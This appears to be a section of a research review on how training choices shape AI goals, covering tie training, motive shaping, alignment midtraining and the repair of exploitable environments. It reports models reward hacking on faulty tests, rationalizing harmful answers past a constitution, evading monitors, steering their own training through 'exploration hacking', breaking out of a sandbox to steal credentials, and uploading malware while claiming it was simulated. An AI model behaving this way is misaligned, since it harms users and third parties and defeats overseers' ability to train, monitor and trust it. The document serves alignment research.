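A different approach weakens the model's preference for the wrong target when a divergence arrives. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) begins with two methods that train a model on pairs of responses, where a judge has picked the better response in each pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on these pairs, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on them directly.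 The paper's theorems suggest that both methods make a model favor every feature that correlates with good responses in training. Neither more data nor perfect judging solves this problem.

Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses and label the winner at random, or include each pair twice with opposite labels. In the coding task with the wrong test for 1900, one program might be wrong only for 1900 and the other only for 2100. If the user is equally likely to need either year, the programs are equally good, but only the first passes the visible tests. A model that aims only to solve the user's problem has no preference between them.

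The random labels don't cancel out for a model that does have a preference. Let $m$ be the strength of its preference for the response labelled as the winner. The standard loss for the pair is

$\ln(1 + e^{-m})$

and the push from the pair is $1/(1+e^{m})$. Suppose the model prefers the program that passes the tests with a strength of 2. When the label agrees, the push to strengthen that preference is 0.12. When the label disagrees, the push to weaken it is 0.88. Over many such pairs, the preference shrinks towards zero. The model's concern for correct programs doesn't shrink in the same way, because it doesn't distinguish the two responses.

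In one test, Thornley and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Other details, such as street number and lobby size, didn't matter but correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The experimenters then removed this correlation or reversed it:

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
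|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differed little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differed a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The extra data from adding ties probably doesn't explain the improvement, because both kinds of tie added the same amount and one helped more. In another experiment, a neural network trained on ordinary preferences got about 25% right when the correlation was reversed, whether it had 2,000 pairs or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, it got about 70% right.

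Tie training has an advantage over planned divergences when developers can't list all the targets a model might learn to pursue. Each pair weakens the model's tendency to pursue any irrelevant feature that differs between the two responses, including features nobody has thought of. It can't do this for features that never vary among the pairs, and some exploits only become available once a model has more freedom or ability than it had in training.

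The method also needs someone to recognize equally good responses. When a reader asked whether it could stop a model from pursuing what merely looks good to a fallible judge, Thornley and colleagues replied that it targets goal misgeneralization rather than faulty rewards. Tie training may make a model less likely to pursue what fools a hasty judge, but it can't do the same for what fools even the most careful judge available. They also studied only preference learning, so it isn't yet clear how well the idea works for an agent that learns from running tests, or how long its effect lasts if a faulty grader then rewards the exploit.

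### Shaping the motives a model tries

Developers might also influence why the model takes the rewarded action. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model trying out different actions during reinforcement learning and trying out different motives for them. They use "motives" to mean high-level features inside the network that affect behaviour across many situations, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

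The score depends on actions, so a considerate model and one that only pretends to be considerate often score the same. Riché and colleagues see this as an opportunity to steer the model's motives. If developers forbid an action that scores well, training keeps pushing the model to get around the ban, for example by deception. If they instead steer the model towards better motives for the same action, it gives up no reward, so this pressure is weaker or absent. Inoculation prompting is an example, because it changes what a rewarded exploit means without making it less rewarding.

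For the coding agent, this would affect which attempts the algorithm can reinforce. Suppose two of its 16 attempts at a faulty test add the special case, one after reasoning about how to score well and the other after concluding that the user wants to match an old spreadsheet. Both score 1. If developers made the second kind of reasoning more common before the agent encountered the test, they could change what the reward strengthens without changing the grader.

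Riché and colleagues argue from theory and report no experiments of their own. They call the existing evidence "suggestive rather than decisive" because no study has cleanly separated the effects of shaping motives from those of shaping actions. They cite, for example, a finding that training on correct solutions can still increase reward hacking if the written reasoning behind those solutions dwells on exploits.

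The proposed techniques have limits too. Developers could discard attempts with bad reasoning, but supervised training on the filtered data can still pass on the trait that the filter was meant to remove. They could also keep the model's internal activity within bounds, but Riché and colleagues expect this to work mainly for choosing among roughly equally good solutions. If training pushes hard in another direction, the model will eventually change in ways the bounds don't cover. The technique would therefore work better when the model's target is still undecided than when faulty graders keep pushing it towards reward.

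A capable model might also shape its own training through *exploration hacking*, which means deliberately controlling which actions it tries in order to influence how training changes it. Riché and colleagues mention a demonstration in which a model produced high-scoring attempts that expressed the motives it preferred. If a model does this, developers who choose the tasks would have less control than they think over what it learns from them.

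One commenter on the work suggests putting the part of each update that changes the model's character into a separate module, which developers could watch during training and discard afterwards. Sudden growth in that module would show developers which environments caused it, and those are probably the exploitable ones. This could help developers find accidental divergences, but the commenter offers it as an idea for others to test.

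### Acting before reinforcement learning begins

Before any of these scores exist, developers can further train a pretrained model on documents about how it should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents that discussed a *model spec*, a statement of the principles a model should follow. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents discussed. This resembles a branching comparison with documents in place of the first divergences, and it shows that early material can change what a model learns from the same later training.

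Such effects weaken with further training, and how much survives depends on the setting in which the model is tested. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects of text about AI in pretraining were smaller after post-training but still present. In a larger test, described in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the aligned action, another on the same number in which AIs chose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. The models still differed on multiple-choice questions and in various chat settings, but not consistently when they acted as agents.

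Neither test included a grader that rewarded the behaviour the documents opposed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) included one in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. This training used synthetic documents, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded following the rules. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules.

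In one version, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Before this training, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of such requests. After 60 steps it did so for 82%, compared with 60% for the models that had learned the constitution. By 120 steps the two rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the models still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay didn't come from the rule developers would have relied on.

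The second version used coding tasks with exploitable graders. The original model's hacking rate on one set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution also learned to hack. But they still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks, which looked nothing like the coding environments. The early training therefore lasted better where the new reward didn't directly contradict it, as one would expect if later divergences determine behavior in cases similar to them.

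The early training also changed how the models broke their rules. The models with the constitution gave 92% of their harmful answers after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The figure for the original model was 34%. After the coding version, monitors caught a smaller share of the hacks by the models with the constitution. A developer who chose good first experiences and then let faulty graders into training could get a model that misbehaves about as often and is harder to catch.

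Early documents can even make a later divergence more damaging. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to protect a model in advance from the broad misalignment that reward hacking can cause. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases, and it learned to hack.

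Models with the documents became more misaligned than models without them. Average misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs with documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs without. The documents had already raised misalignment before reinforcement learning, mainly in a test of whether the model would disrupt a monitor, but the difference remained when the experimenters left that test out. Models with the documents also learned to hack sooner. Putting the same permission in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the broad misalignment.

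Jose and Stastny explain the failure by saying that documents can create a new association but can't easily replace an old one. In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views led models to show those views once they learned to hack. But the association between cheating and being a bad model comes from pretraining and seems hard to overwrite. This limits what developers can choose at a late stage, and Jose and Stastny's tests of the model's stated beliefs did not reveal that the attempt had failed.

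Rewarding good conduct directly may hold up better than describing it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. According to Khursheed and colleagues, these models also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models that had received the same amount of other training.

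### Removing exploitable environments

Developers can remove accidental divergences instead of adding planned ones. In the invented example, cutting them from 0.1% to 0.01% of episodes raises the chance that a planned divergence comes first from 91% to 99%.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much can depend on this. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on the company's own environments that they knew to be exploitable, 80 of them according to Anthropic. The model learned to hack its rewards, and in simulated cybersecurity tasks it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

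The model appeared aligned in tests that had neither a clear grader nor a misaligned way to earn reward. Qi and colleagues describe it as seeking reward on the current episode, and found no sign that it pursued self-preservation or reward beyond that episode. The result is fairly direct evidence that faulty graders can turn a model into a reward-seeker. But the model was trained on many exploitable episodes, so the experiment didn't show that the first few were decisive.

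Keeping such environments out of ordinary training has proved difficult. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before returning to training. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and some flawed environments went undetected. After the security incidents it disclosed in July, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed out of use pending review.

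When an accidental divergence enters training, developers can return to an earlier version of the model if they saved one. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It discarded three days of training, returned to a version that hadn't learned this, and changed the environments before continuing, in effect choosing again which divergences the model would meet. This works only if someone notices the behaviour while a suitable earlier version exists, and an exploit that resembles honest work may go unnoticed for much longer than three days.

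Removing faulty tasks also can't by itself push a model towards the intended outcome. If developers removed every task where passing the tests conflicts with solving the user's problem, the agent's training record would again fit both aims. The agent might then first face a conflict between them while working for a user. Repairing a faulty task by adding a sound hidden check can be more useful than deleting it, because the repaired task still separates the two aims and now rewards solving the user's problem.

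Such a repair may not last as models improve. An agent can learn to search the file system for the hidden check, as GPT-OSS-120b did when it found expected answers in files during its training. The special case for 1900 would still fail, but copying the stored answers would succeed, so an episode meant to teach the agent to solve the problem would reward a new exploit. Developers would have to recheck old environments with each more capable model.

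Developers also have to imagine the situations in which targets will conflict. Anthropic reports in its assessment of the incidents that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. In one such exercise, its model Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while maintaining that everything was simulated. When Anthropic later recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that Anthropic had kept out of training. This suggests planned training can help with cases it didn't include, but the newer models' results show that it can still miss a lot.
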